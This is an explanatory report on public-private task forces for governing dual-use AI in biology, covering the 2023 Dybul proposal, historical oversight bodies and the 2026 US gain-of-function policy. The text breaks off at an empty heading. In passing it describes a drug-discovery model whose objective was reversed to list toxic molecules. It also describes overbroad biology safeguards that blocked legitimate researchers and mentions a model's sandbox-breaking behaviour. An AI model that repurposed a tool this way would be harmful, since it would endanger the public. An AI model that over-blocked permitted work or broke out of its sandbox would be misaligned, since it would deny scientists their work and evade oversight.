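# Public-private task forces for dual-use AI in biology: how they are built and how they have performed

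## What dual-use AI in biology is, and who knows what about it

Dual-use AI in biology means AI systems that can help people do beneficial biological work but can also help them make harmful agents. The same model that helps one laboratory design a vaccine could help another group make a toxin or a pathogen. One proposal for governing such systems is the public-private task force, a group with a government mandate whose members come from agencies, companies and universities. Supporters base much of their case on the claim that no single party knows enough to govern these systems alone. Judging that claim requires knowing roughly what the systems do and who can observe them.

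### Two kinds of system, two worries

In *AIxBio*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security singles out two classes of AI model, large language models (LLMs) and biological design tools. LLMs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are general-purpose systems that learn mainly from text and can answer questions and carry out tasks. A biologist might ask one to summarise the literature, plan an experiment or work out why the last experiment failed. Biological design tools learn from biological data instead, and predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, writes new DNA.

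Each class raises a different concern. The Federation of American Scientists gathered more than 50 experts in June 2025. Several feared that LLMs would enable more people to do harm, while others were more concerned that design tools would expand what a skilled group could attempt (*Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks*, 2026). Remedies for one concern may do little about the other. For example, a chatbot that refuses dangerous questions hinders a beginner but doesn't affect an expert who runs a design tool on her own computer.

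Steph Guerra (2026), a biologist at the think tank RAND, warns that AI could also help someone get around the controls on biological materials. The two classes of AI are also merging, as LLMs now operate design tools as part of longer tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a case in which Claude designed protein binders on its own and laboratory tests confirmed that they worked.

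### One project, from question to laboratory

Suppose a new respiratory virus appears and a university team wants to develop a vaccine. The team first asks which part of the virus the immune system should learn to recognise. An LLM can collect what earlier groups found about related viruses and help plan the work.

The next step is to design the vaccine. Many modern vaccines show the body a single viral protein, locked in the shape that best provokes a protective response. In 2020, researchers published a measured structure of the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein six weeks after the virus's sequence was released. Even that speed was partly luck, because the small changes that hold the spike in shape came from years of laboratory work on an earlier coronavirus, MERS. The National Academies (2025), in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, estimated that AlphaFold or a similar tool could now predict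 the structure of such a protein within hours, and that generative tools could propose many more ways to stabilise it.

At this point the vaccine is a DNA sequence in a text file. The team sends the sequence to a company that makes DNA to order, and the company checks both the sequence and the customer for signs of danger, a practice called synthesis screening. When the DNA arrives, the team puts it into cells, which make the protein. The team then begins a long round of tests to see whether the protein folds properly and whether animals produce antibodies against it. Many designs fail these tests and have to be reworked on the computer.

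Misuse could occur at any of these stages. Someone with bad intentions could ask the LLM for the same kind of planning help. At the design stage, a user could reverse a tool's objective. Chan and colleagues recount how researchers changed a drug-discovery model to reward toxicity rather than penalise it, and within hours had a list of tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, though making any of them would take further work. At the ordering stage, a harmful sequence might go undetected because it no longer resembles anything on the manufacturer's list. In the laboratory, an LLM might help with troubleshooting, and robots can already do some of the manual work.

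How much the last stage protects the public depends on what the person is making. The National Academies' committee saw much less of a bottleneck in making one protein than in making something as complex as a virus. The smaller bottleneck helps people who develop antibodies, but it also means less protection against protein toxins.

### Where capability stands in late 2026

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, measures chemical and biological capability against two thresholds of its own. CB-1 concerns making existing weapons, and CB-2 concerns making novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic's reason is that the model shares several weaknesses that had already ruled out CB-2 for a sister model, Mythos 5.1, and that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can substitute for scarce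 human experts.

Anthropic's recent models may fall only slightly short of its CB-2 threshold. In June, in its card for *Claude Fable 5* and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, the company called its CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By November it had a stronger model, Mythos 5.2, which it also judged short of CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces results from the exercise behind that decision, in which expert teams used the model to work on demanding research scenarios. Graders estimated that repeating the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model poor at judging whether an idea was new. Mowshowitz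 agrees with the decision but objects that nobody outside the company knows what score would have reversed it.

In the landmark result for design tools, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria but not human cells. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses. This went beyond designing single molecules, but the advance was limited. The team worked from a small phage, ΦX174. Chan and colleagues cite later work in which Evo 2's viable genomes stayed close to known sequences, and they know of no published study in which anyone has used AI to design a novel human pathogen and shown that it works. On the medical side, Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* mentions a Californian laboratory that claims to have given a patient an AI-made virus to attack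 antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

### The doubters' case

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that scientists have not yet reached a consensus on the level of risk, though he also thinks scientists and policymakers are unprepared for it. The Irish Times carried the article as *Artificial intelligence*.

The doubters' best argument concerns tacit skill, the part of laboratory work that people learn with their hands and seldom write down. Uplift is how much better people do a biological task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. Chan and colleagues report that novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks. They also report that the leading model in one test of virology troubleshooting scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering in their own fields.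 But in the laboratory, a randomised trial of novices with mid-2025 models found no significant gain in completed tasks.

That trial supports the doubters less firmly than it first appears. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. If wrong advice was one of the obstacles, better models could remove it. Nobody has demonstrated this in the lab, and a full demonstration may never come. "You can't test biology end to end," Guerra told the Financial Times, because no one can let a test subject build a weapon.

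Scarce data also limits what design tools can do. They learn from measurements, and biologists have far fewer good measurements of what makes an organism dangerous than they have raw sequences. The same shortage holds back medicine. Chan and colleagues list features of real genomes that Evo 2 reproduces badly, including long-range organisation and the stretches that regulate genes.

Safeguards also prevent some research. AlphaFold3's developers had planned to block the design of certain viral sequences, so they at first denied access to vaccine researchers who wanted to use it against mpox. The researchers got access after a delay of several weeks. Anthropic has had the same problem on a larger scale. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company cut the biology blocks on its Fable 5 model by about 85% to reduce false positives.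 According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026), the later Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a weaker model, but life scientists can apply for the less restricted version. Limiting a model, dataset or capability to vetted users is called managed access. A cut of 85% in about two months suggests that Anthropic's original blocks were far too broad, to the detriment of biologists.

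### Who knows what

Different people see different stages of the vaccine project. The developer of an LLM sees the questions users ask, unless the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. The DNA manufacturer sees the order, and the biologists see the experimental results. Intelligence agencies may know something about the intentions of a group that never appears in any of those records.

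| Party | What it knows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Test results, including those for unreleased models; what users ask, and which accounts look suspicious | Whether an answer works at the bench; what a user really intends; any use of an open-weight model after download |
| Intelligence and health agencies | Which groups have sought weapons; how outbreaks start and spread | Company logs and unpublished test results, unless a company shares them |
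| Working biologists | Which steps tend to fail; which designs are plausible; what a blocked request costs in lost research | Secret threat reports; other people's queries and orders; most models before release |
| DNA manufacturers | The exact sequence, and the customer who ordered it | What an unfamiliar sequence does, which tool designed it, and what it is for |

In September Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). DNA manufacturers would not learn of those conversations unless someone passed them on, and Anthropic cannot tell from a conversation what the user later ordered or grew. Manufacturers see the order but not necessarily its purpose, and the National Academies' committee pointed out that the function of a novel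 design is hard to infer without knowing its intended use. The committee also noted that in 2025, beyond guidance on checking the customer, there was no standard for what information should accompany an order.

### A mixed body or a regulator

The case for a mixed body, meaning any standing group in which government and private actors both take part, is that each participant holds part of the answer to questions such as whether a new model makes a certain class of toxin easier to produce. The developer can supply the test, a biologist can say whether the test resembles real work, an agency can say whether anyone is trying to make such a toxin, and a manufacturer can say whether the order would pass its checks. They also need a confidential setting, because some of what they would tell one another is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm.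 Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable similarly described responsibility as fragmented across agencies, jurisdictions and companies, and several wanted two routes for test results, a public one for accountability and a protected one for sensitive detail.

Speed is another argument for task forces. One participant complained that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and tested models from 2022. If an agency waits for published evidence before it starts a formal rulemaking, it will be regulating models that few people still use.

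Those who prefer an ordinary regulator, a public agency with legal powers over the companies, can point out how much now depends on trusting the companies. Anthropic wrote the CB-2 threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. ConductAtlas's *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic also reworded the threshold this year. It had covered models that could help "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and it now covers models that could replace world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, though on its face the new test is harder to meet. In August, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its bioweapon filters had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing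 the lapse, but a regulator with inspection powers would not have had to rely on the company to do so.

Public-private bodies also risk capture, which means they may come to serve the interests of the companies they are meant to oversee. Regulators face this risk too, but a public-private body includes those companies from the start and sometimes takes their money. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced backing of up to £300 million for a new British lab, including about £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for the use of their models. This may be harmless because the lab does research and makes no rules, but a body that had to judge those models would be in an awkward position if it were funded the same way.

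Governments can also learn what models can do by testing them, as the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body, does. *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the institute found models gave stronger answers to biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA commonly used in laboratories, from start to finish.

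Because the parties know different things, they have good reason to pool their knowledge, but much less reason to make decisions together. A regulator could demand logs, test results and order records by law if a legislature gave it the power to do so and the staff to read them. It is harder to compel people to share their judgement. A biologist who suspects that a company's test is too easy needs to see the test to give useful criticism, and the company's evaluators will be franker about the test's weak points with colleagues than with an inspector who can fine them.

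## The 2023 task-force proposal and the forms such bodies take

In July 2023 Mark Dybul, a physician and former head of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, urged governments to set up public-private task forces on the risks of AI, with technical working groups under them. He was writing as chair of a meeting organised by Helena, an American organisation that runs some projects as businesses and others, including this one, as non-profits.

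### From a virus hunt to Bellagio

In *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2024), Helena traces its interest in the subject to DEEP VZN, a $125 million programme that the US Agency for International Development launched in October 2021. The agency planned to collect tens of thousands of wildlife samples, characterise up to 12,000 unknown viruses and publish their genomes openly, hoping to find dangerous viruses before they spread to people. Helena feared that the published genomes would help people who wanted to engineer a pathogen, particularly as AI made the engineering easier. It began raising its objections with senior officials only after the programme had started. A wider group of scientists and policymakers also took objections to senior officials. The agency ended the programme in July 2023, giving as its reason that hunting for unknown viruses was no longer a priority.

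In January 2023 Helena began a six-month review of biological risks and consulted nearly 100 experts. It then brought senior people from industry, government, think tanks and universities to the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy for two and a half days. They talked mainly about AI, but also about research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Dybul, a member of Helena, wrote up the results as a Chairperson's Statement, with input from the participants.

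A chair's statement commits participants to less than a joint declaration would. Many participants at Bellagio held government posts and contributed under the Chatham House rule, which allows people to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. A group of experts publicly endorsed the statement, but outsiders can't tell whether the officials, whose governments would have had to create the task forces, supported the idea.

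### What Dybul asked for

Dybul wanted task forces set up immediately, "at the highest executive levels", in countries, regions and multinational bodies. Each would have subordinate working groups for specific AI risks. The task forces and working groups would combine expertise from several sectors, including advanced biosecurity expertise, and would work regularly with other agencies, governments and international organisations. The task forces would also need to be funded and run in ways that protected them from undue influence.

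According to Helena's summary of the statement, the task forces would mainly watch for and respond to new threats, and consider whether and how to control access to powerful AI models. For access control, Dybul suggested borrowing from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify who their clients are. A similar rule for orders would require suppliers to find out what a customer is buying and why. He wanted such policies tied to organisations that could enforce them.

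The working groups have a longer list:

- develop tools and policies for synthesis screening that also cover individuals with benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory;
- find ways to test AI models, and consider how liability, regulation or other measures could hold developers to account;
- run exercises in which people assess the threats to a system, build defences and then attack them;
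- recommend rigorous assessments of risk and benefit for research that could cause large-scale harm;
- develop norms for new problems, such as the creation and sharing of hazardous datasets, drawing on practice in cybersecurity and nuclear security;
- help other working groups counter AI-generated misinformation about biology.

This is a lot to give to subordinate groups, and some of it is not technical. Specialists can work out how to test a model for dangerous knowledge of virology, but who should pay if the model contributes to an outbreak is a political question. A group that includes employees of AI companies is an odd choice to decide it.

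Dybul left the strongest measures to governments, which would make DNA screening mandatory, tighten oversight of research on enhanced pathogens and set up independent review of that research. His task forces would therefore mostly advise, though their duty to respond to threats could mean anything from writing a memo to ordering a company to withdraw a model.

Helena's summary does not specify who would appoint the members. A minister might choose people who are easy to work with, while companies choosing their own representatives might send lobbyists rather than the researchers who run the tests. The summary also does not include a rule for settling disagreements. A company could block a warning about its own model if the task force needed consensus, while the result of a vote would depend on how many seats each sector had.

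The summary also doesn't specify a funding source, though Dybul wanted the source to protect the task forces. Public funding would leave them vulnerable to a change of government, and company funding would risk industry capture. Philanthropy would avoid both problems, but donors could push their own views.

Last, the proposal does not say when the work would end. Governments often use task forces for temporary problems, but Dybul wanted continuous monitoring, which has no natural end. A good reason for wanting it is an old dilemma from the study of technology, which *Governing the AI–biotech convergence* (Trump, Cummings and colleagues, 2026) applies to this field: early on, nobody knows enough to design good controls, and by the time they do, the technology is too widespread to change easily. A task force with a two-year term could disband just as it was becoming useful.

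Some of this vagueness was probably unavoidable, because Dybul was writing for many governments, and appointment rules that suit the United States may not suit the European Union. But anyone adopting his design would have to supply the missing details, because they determine whether a task force can act on what it learns.

### How much influence the statement had

Helena claims that the statement and related discussions influenced US executive orders on AI, Senate testimony, and reports responding to Britain's AI Safety Summit, and links to one example of each.

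The testimony is the easiest to confirm. On 8 November 2023 Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave written testimony to a Senate subcommittee. In *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* (Inglesby, 2023), he cites the statement when he warns that attackers could exploit gaps in DNA screening, and in the next paragraph he calls for mandatory screening to secure the "digital-to-physical frontier", a phrase Helena also uses in its summary.

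Inglesby wanted Congress to let the health department require everyone who buys synthetic DNA to use suppliers that screen. He also wanted a rapid study of whether existing policy covered the worst biological risks, a legal requirement that developers test risky models, and an agency to audit them. He did not ask for a task force, and his proposals are closer to conventional regulation than to Dybul's design.

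The evidence is weaker for the report that Helena links to, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023), which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, published just before the summit. None of its 79 endnotes cites the statement, and Dybul is not on its list of participants. The statement could still have influenced the report through conversation. But Dybul put his task forces near the top of government, whereas Carter and colleagues were willing to let organisations outside government do much of the work. They proposed an international forum as the main place for AI developers, officials and independent biosecurity experts to work out safeguards and share good practice. For national governments, they suggested faster rulemaking, writing policy jointly with outside experts, or giving more authority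 to nimble non-governmental bodies.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Several of its biological provisions, which Inglesby described in his testimony, resemble what Dybul had asked for. The order directed the White House science office to write a framework for synthesis screening, and directed agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy from suppliers that follow it. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop guidance for testing models, and the Energy Department to develop tools for evaluating their biological capabilities. Companies building the most capable dual-use models had to report their safety-test results to the Commerce Department. The order also called for several studies, one of which became the National Academies' report on AI in the life sciences.

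In each case the order did less than Dybul had proposed. He had wanted mandatory screening, with tools and policies that covered more than publicly funded laboratories, but the order covered only federally funded buyers. Inglesby suspected that the executive branch lacked the legal power to go further. He also read the order as requiring a company to report its tests only if it had chosen to run any.

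None of the biological measures that Inglesby lists creates a public-private task force. The order assigns each one to an existing department or agency. Other people had also pressed for the parts of the order that match the statement. Inglesby notes that his own centre, other researchers and DNA manufacturers had all called for a screening framework. The White House science office also had other sources of advice, since its assistant director for biosecurity, Greg McKelvey, is listed as a participant in Carter and colleagues' report. The statement may have reinforced advice that officials were already getting, but it is hard to credit it with more. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

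In its own account of its impact, Helena mentions no task force, only requests to brief officials at the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. The regular exchange between governments that Dybul wanted has mostly taken place at separate events. In October 2024 the Biden administration hosted an international meeting on AI in the life sciences, the first of its kind according to Axios' *Global summit blends AI and biotech* (2024). In February 2025 RAND and NTI held a workshop in Paris for policymakers, developers and biosecurity experts. Participants wanted governments to agree in advance which measurable signs of danger would trigger which response, according to *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025). They also urged the organisers to keep the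 collaboration going, which suggests that no permanent body existed.

Experts are still asking for similar arrangements in 2026. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable wanted lasting public-private channels for technical work and information sharing. In July, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) called for "sustained public-private cooperation" from prevention to recovery. A working group, in a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2026), wanted a biopreparedness office within the National Security Council, with authority to integrate the federal biopreparedness budget. That office would rank about as high as Dybul's task forces, but it would be part of the government rather than a public-private body.

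### Five forms of mixed body

Public-private bodies work in very different ways. If a developer's tests suggested that its next model could redesign a known toxin so that DNA manufacturers' checks would miss it, the response would depend on the kind of body that learned of it.

An **advisory committee** is a panel of outside experts that an agency appoints to advise it, as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee did for the US National Institutes of Health. Such a committee could study the test results and recommend that the developer delay the release, but the agency would make any decision, and it might not have the power to stop a release.

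A **government unit staffed partly from industry** hires people from companies and universities to work as officials. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, the forerunner of today's AI Security Institute, was one. If the developer gave it access to the model, such a unit could repeat the tests itself and report the findings directly to a minister.

In a **consortium convened by government**, an agency sets a programme of work and outside organisations contribute their own staff and tools, as in the AI consortium run by NIST. The members could turn the developer's test into a shared one, so that the next company wouldn't have to design its own, but they would be less useful if the model was due for release within days.

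In an **industry or non-profit forum with officials taking part**, the private organiser is in charge and the officials attend as guests. One example is the AIxBio Global Forum, which grew out of Carter's proposal. According to NTI, its first meeting included experts from China and the United States. A forum could alert developers in countries whose governments rarely share such warnings, if the developer that found the problem agreed to disclose it.

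In a **jointly resourced laboratory**, government and companies contribute money, computing power or staff to a shared research programme. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab fits this description. Its scientists might build a screening method that catches the redesigned toxin, but they would have no say in whether the model is released.

The table shows how each form usually works, though individual bodies vary.

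| Form | Example | Convener | What it can decide | Who pays | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee | Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (US) | An agency or minister | What advice to give | The agency | As long as the agency renews it |
| Government unit with industry staff | Frontier AI Taskforce (UK) | A minister or head of government | Whatever its department lets it decide | Taxpayers | Until ministers close or reorganise it |
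| Consortium convened by government | NIST's AI consortium (US) | An agency | Technical proposals, which the agency may adopt | The agency pays for coordination, and members for their own work | As long as the agency runs it and members take part |
| Forum with officials taking part | AIxBio Global Forum (international) | A non-profit or industry group | Its own statements and guidance | Donors or member companies | As long as the funders stay |
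| Jointly resourced laboratory | AI Biosecurity Lab (UK) | A government and its partners | Its own research, within their agreement | Both sides, in money or in kind | The term of the agreement |

Dybul's task force could fit more than one row. Its place at the top of government suggests a unit in a president's or prime minister's office, while its mixed membership suggests an advisory committee. The choice matters most for the members from industry. In a government unit, they become officials and answer to a minister, which gives the public some protection against their old loyalties, but their knowledge of the latest models goes out of date. On a committee, they keep their jobs, so their knowledge stays current but they still have conflicts of interest. A government could also combine forms, with a small unit at the top and a consortium doing the technical work below it.

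His demand for independent funding is easiest to meet in the first two forms, because the state pays for both, and hardest in the laboratory. Britain's lab, for example, has credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Apart from the government unit, these bodies mostly produce soft law, meaning guidelines, standards and codes that nobody can enforce in court. Trump and colleagues favour soft law for fast-moving technology because people can revise it quickly, whereas changing the Biological Weapons Convention, they note, takes the agreement of all 183 member states. They accept that soft law has weak enforcement and limited democratic legitimacy, but argue that voluntary industry standards can cover more of a sector than mandatory rules do. For this claim they cite only an earlier article by several of the same researchers and a 2025 paper on dangerous capabilities in biological AI models.

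DNA screening in the United States is a difficult case for that argument. Manufacturers have had voluntary standards for years, but the Belfer Center at Harvard finds that screening is still not binding on the whole private market. A company that screens carefully can lose a suspicious customer to one that doesn't. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping (The Deep Dive, *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*). Inglesby and Dybul also signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, three years after Dybul asked governments to make screening mandatory in his own statement.

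## Mandate: what a mixed body may decide

Most mixed bodies can only make recommendations. Depending on who acts on it, a recommendation can remain advice or become agreed practice, a funding condition or law.

Suppose a working group concludes that an outside expert should test every new biological design tool before release. As advice, this binds nobody, including the agency that asked for it. If the leading developers agree to the testing, it covers them for as long as they keep it up, but a newcomer can ignore it. An agency could make the test a condition of its grants. That would cover most research universities, because few of them can do without federal money, but it would miss a company that has never applied for a grant. Covering everyone in the country requires a law, or a regulation under one, and a mixed body can't pass laws or issue regulations.

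A binding instrument doesn't always bring closer supervision than a voluntary one. Zhang (2026), in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, compares the main instruments in biology. The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty but has no mechanism for verifying that states comply. ISO 35001, a standard for managing risk in laboratories, is voluntary but offers external audits, so a laboratory that pays for one may be examined more closely than a government that has signed the treaty.

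The United States has regulated much biological research through funding conditions rather than law. The Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties in its report *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold, use or transfer certain dangerous agents and toxins. Federal policy does not cover most other privately funded research. This arrangement dates from the 1970s, when biologists first asked the government to supervise them.

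### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had a much easier way to move genes into bacteria, and many laboratories would soon be able to do similar work. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

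In a July 1974 letter in *Science*, Berg's committee asked researchers everywhere to hold off from experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and from those that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for a standing advisory committee, which NIH created that October. Nobody could enforce the pause, but researchers appear to have kept to it. Compliance was easier because few laboratories could yet do the experiments and the pause had a natural end, a conference due the following February.

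About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, came to that conference at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants wanted to defer a few experiments. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda, so the precautions dealt with accidents.

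The new NIH committee, soon known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, first met immediately after the Asilomar conference and spent over a year turning the conference's general statement into rules. NIH issued the rules in June 1976 as guidelines that sorted experiments into classes and set a minimum level of containment for each. Gillum (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Safety*, calls the guidelines a pivotal point in biosafety policy.

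NIH had no statutory power to police laboratories, but it decided who received its grants. A university that took an NIH grant for this kind of research agreed to follow the guidelines and set up its own biosafety committee, and it could lose the grant if it broke the guidelines. NIH withdrew some of the funding of Martin Cline, a haematologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the approvals he needed.

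This arrangement did not cover companies. Congress considered more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, several of which would have extended the guidelines to industry, but passed none of them. Most companies said they would follow the guidelines anyway, and they had several reasons to. Doing so weakened the case for a law. A company that ignored the guidelines would have struggled to defend itself before a jury if its bacteria made someone ill. Companies also relied on university scientists who already worked under the guidelines. Some towns, starting with Cambridge, Massachusetts, had made the guidelines compulsory for every laboratory within their limits.

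In 1980 NIH gave companies a formal way to submit projects while keeping their trade secrets confidential. The committee then reviewed plans to grow insulin-producing bacteria in volumes above ten litres, the guidelines' threshold for special permission. Companies got a federal committee's approval for a product that worried the public. But NIH could not fine companies, and they had no NIH grants for it to cut off.

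The committee's role shrank for two reasons. First, as experience grew and the feared accidents did not happen, NIH relaxed the guidelines, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments were exempt. Second, agencies with legal powers took over what remained. In 1984 a federal judge blocked an outdoor test of altered bacteria that the committee had recommended, because NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects. Two years later the White House divided oversight of biotechnology products among the agencies that already regulated food, drugs, pesticides and plants.

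The committee's remaining work was human gene therapy, and it debated proposed trials in public. The Food and Drug Administration had legal authority over the same trials, and researchers complained about the double review. NIH gave up its power of approval in 1997 and kept the committee as an adviser. In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. NIH then discovered that researchers running trials with the same type of virus had promptly reported to it only 39 of 691 serious adverse events, although its guidelines required them to report every one. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's reviews of individual trials and replaced it with a panel on emerging technologies.

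For about a decade, an advisory committee shaped what an entire field did, because NIH funded much of the field and companies thought a law might be coming. Developers of large AI models raise their money from investors and customers instead, so a government that wanted similar leverage over them would have to use something else they want, such as public contracts.

### The H5N1 papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the US government set up in 2004, could advise federal agencies on research that others might misuse, but it awarded no grants and could not stop a journal from publishing.

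In 2011 two NIH-funded groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread easily among them. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The government asked the board for advice.

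The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work. Officials relayed this request in December 2011. The journals were willing to consider it if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them, for instance to recognise a dangerous strain in poultry. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which eventually lasted a year.

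The government never found a workable way to share the details. It had not classified the research, so anyone could request the full papers under freedom of information law, and export rules complicated sending the details abroad. In February a World Health Organization meeting, at which flu specialists were heavily represented, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board met again at the end of March 2012. It had received revised manuscripts and a classified briefing, and Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. This time the members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, a member who opposed the decision, complained to NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to get that result. Both papers were published by the end of June.

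The board of eminent scientists could only make requests, but one Dutch ministry could make Fouchier wait for permission under an ordinary export law. The government told him that he needed a licence before he could send his revised paper to *Science*. He objected but applied, and the government granted the licence.

The board's advice delayed publication by several months, during which the researchers clarified their papers. It had a larger effect on later research. Just before the second vote, the government published a policy that required agencies to review certain experiments with 15 dangerous agents and toxins. Gillum traces the steps that followed, which included a 2013 framework for funding H5N1 work of this kind, a 2014 pause in funding for some experiments on influenza, MERS and SARS viruses, and a new review framework in 2017. Gillum also concludes that American policy in this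 field has usually reacted to incidents rather than anticipated them. In this case, NIH had funded the experiments, but the board saw them only after they were finished. A task force that first hears of an AI model in the week of its release would have the same problem.

### What the 2025 order changed

President Trump's executive order of May 2025 on biological research again works mainly through funding. According to Mondaq's summary, *Improving The Safety And Security Of Biological Research (Trump EO Tracker)*, the order told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to end federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, suspend such support elsewhere, and replace the 2024 oversight policy within 120 days. Gain-of-function research here means research that gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. The order also called for a revised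 DNA screening framework and a strategy covering research that receives no federal funding.

The new oversight policy came more than ten months late. The office approved it on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency. The policy itself, published under the same title (United States Government, 2026), bars federal funding for experiments that would make an agent dangerous in any of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or infecting new hosts, if the results could seriously harm society. The ferret experiments of 2011 would probably fall under that ban.

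Work that only might have such results can still get funding after a review. The researcher's institution assesses the risks and benefits, a single independent board for the whole government aims to make a recommendation within 90 days, and the funding agency then decides. The board can also audit up to a quarter of the cases each year in which researchers declared that their work raised no concern, a power that the biosecurity advisory board of 2011 never had.

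Under the funding condition, an institution that fails to recognise and report dangerous results can lose its federal life-science money for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) adds that false certifications could bring claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid out on false statements. Universities with federal funding must also report relevant experiments that somebody else pays for, so the government learns about private work too. It strongly encourages companies with no federal money to follow the policy but does not require them to, and warns that ignoring it may count against future applications. In a footnote, the United States Government accepts that stopping all such research would take further legislation.

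The policy regulates AI lightly. Its ban exempts purely computational work, including using a model to design a new agent, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the designed agent. As Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted, the White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but the group consists of government agencies, which will have to get most of their information about new models from outside government.

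Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own guidance. The 2025 suspension stays in force until they do and the review system exists. Scientists gave the policy mixed reviews, and even some who want tighter rules fear its vague wording will confuse people about which studies the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

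### When competitors agree

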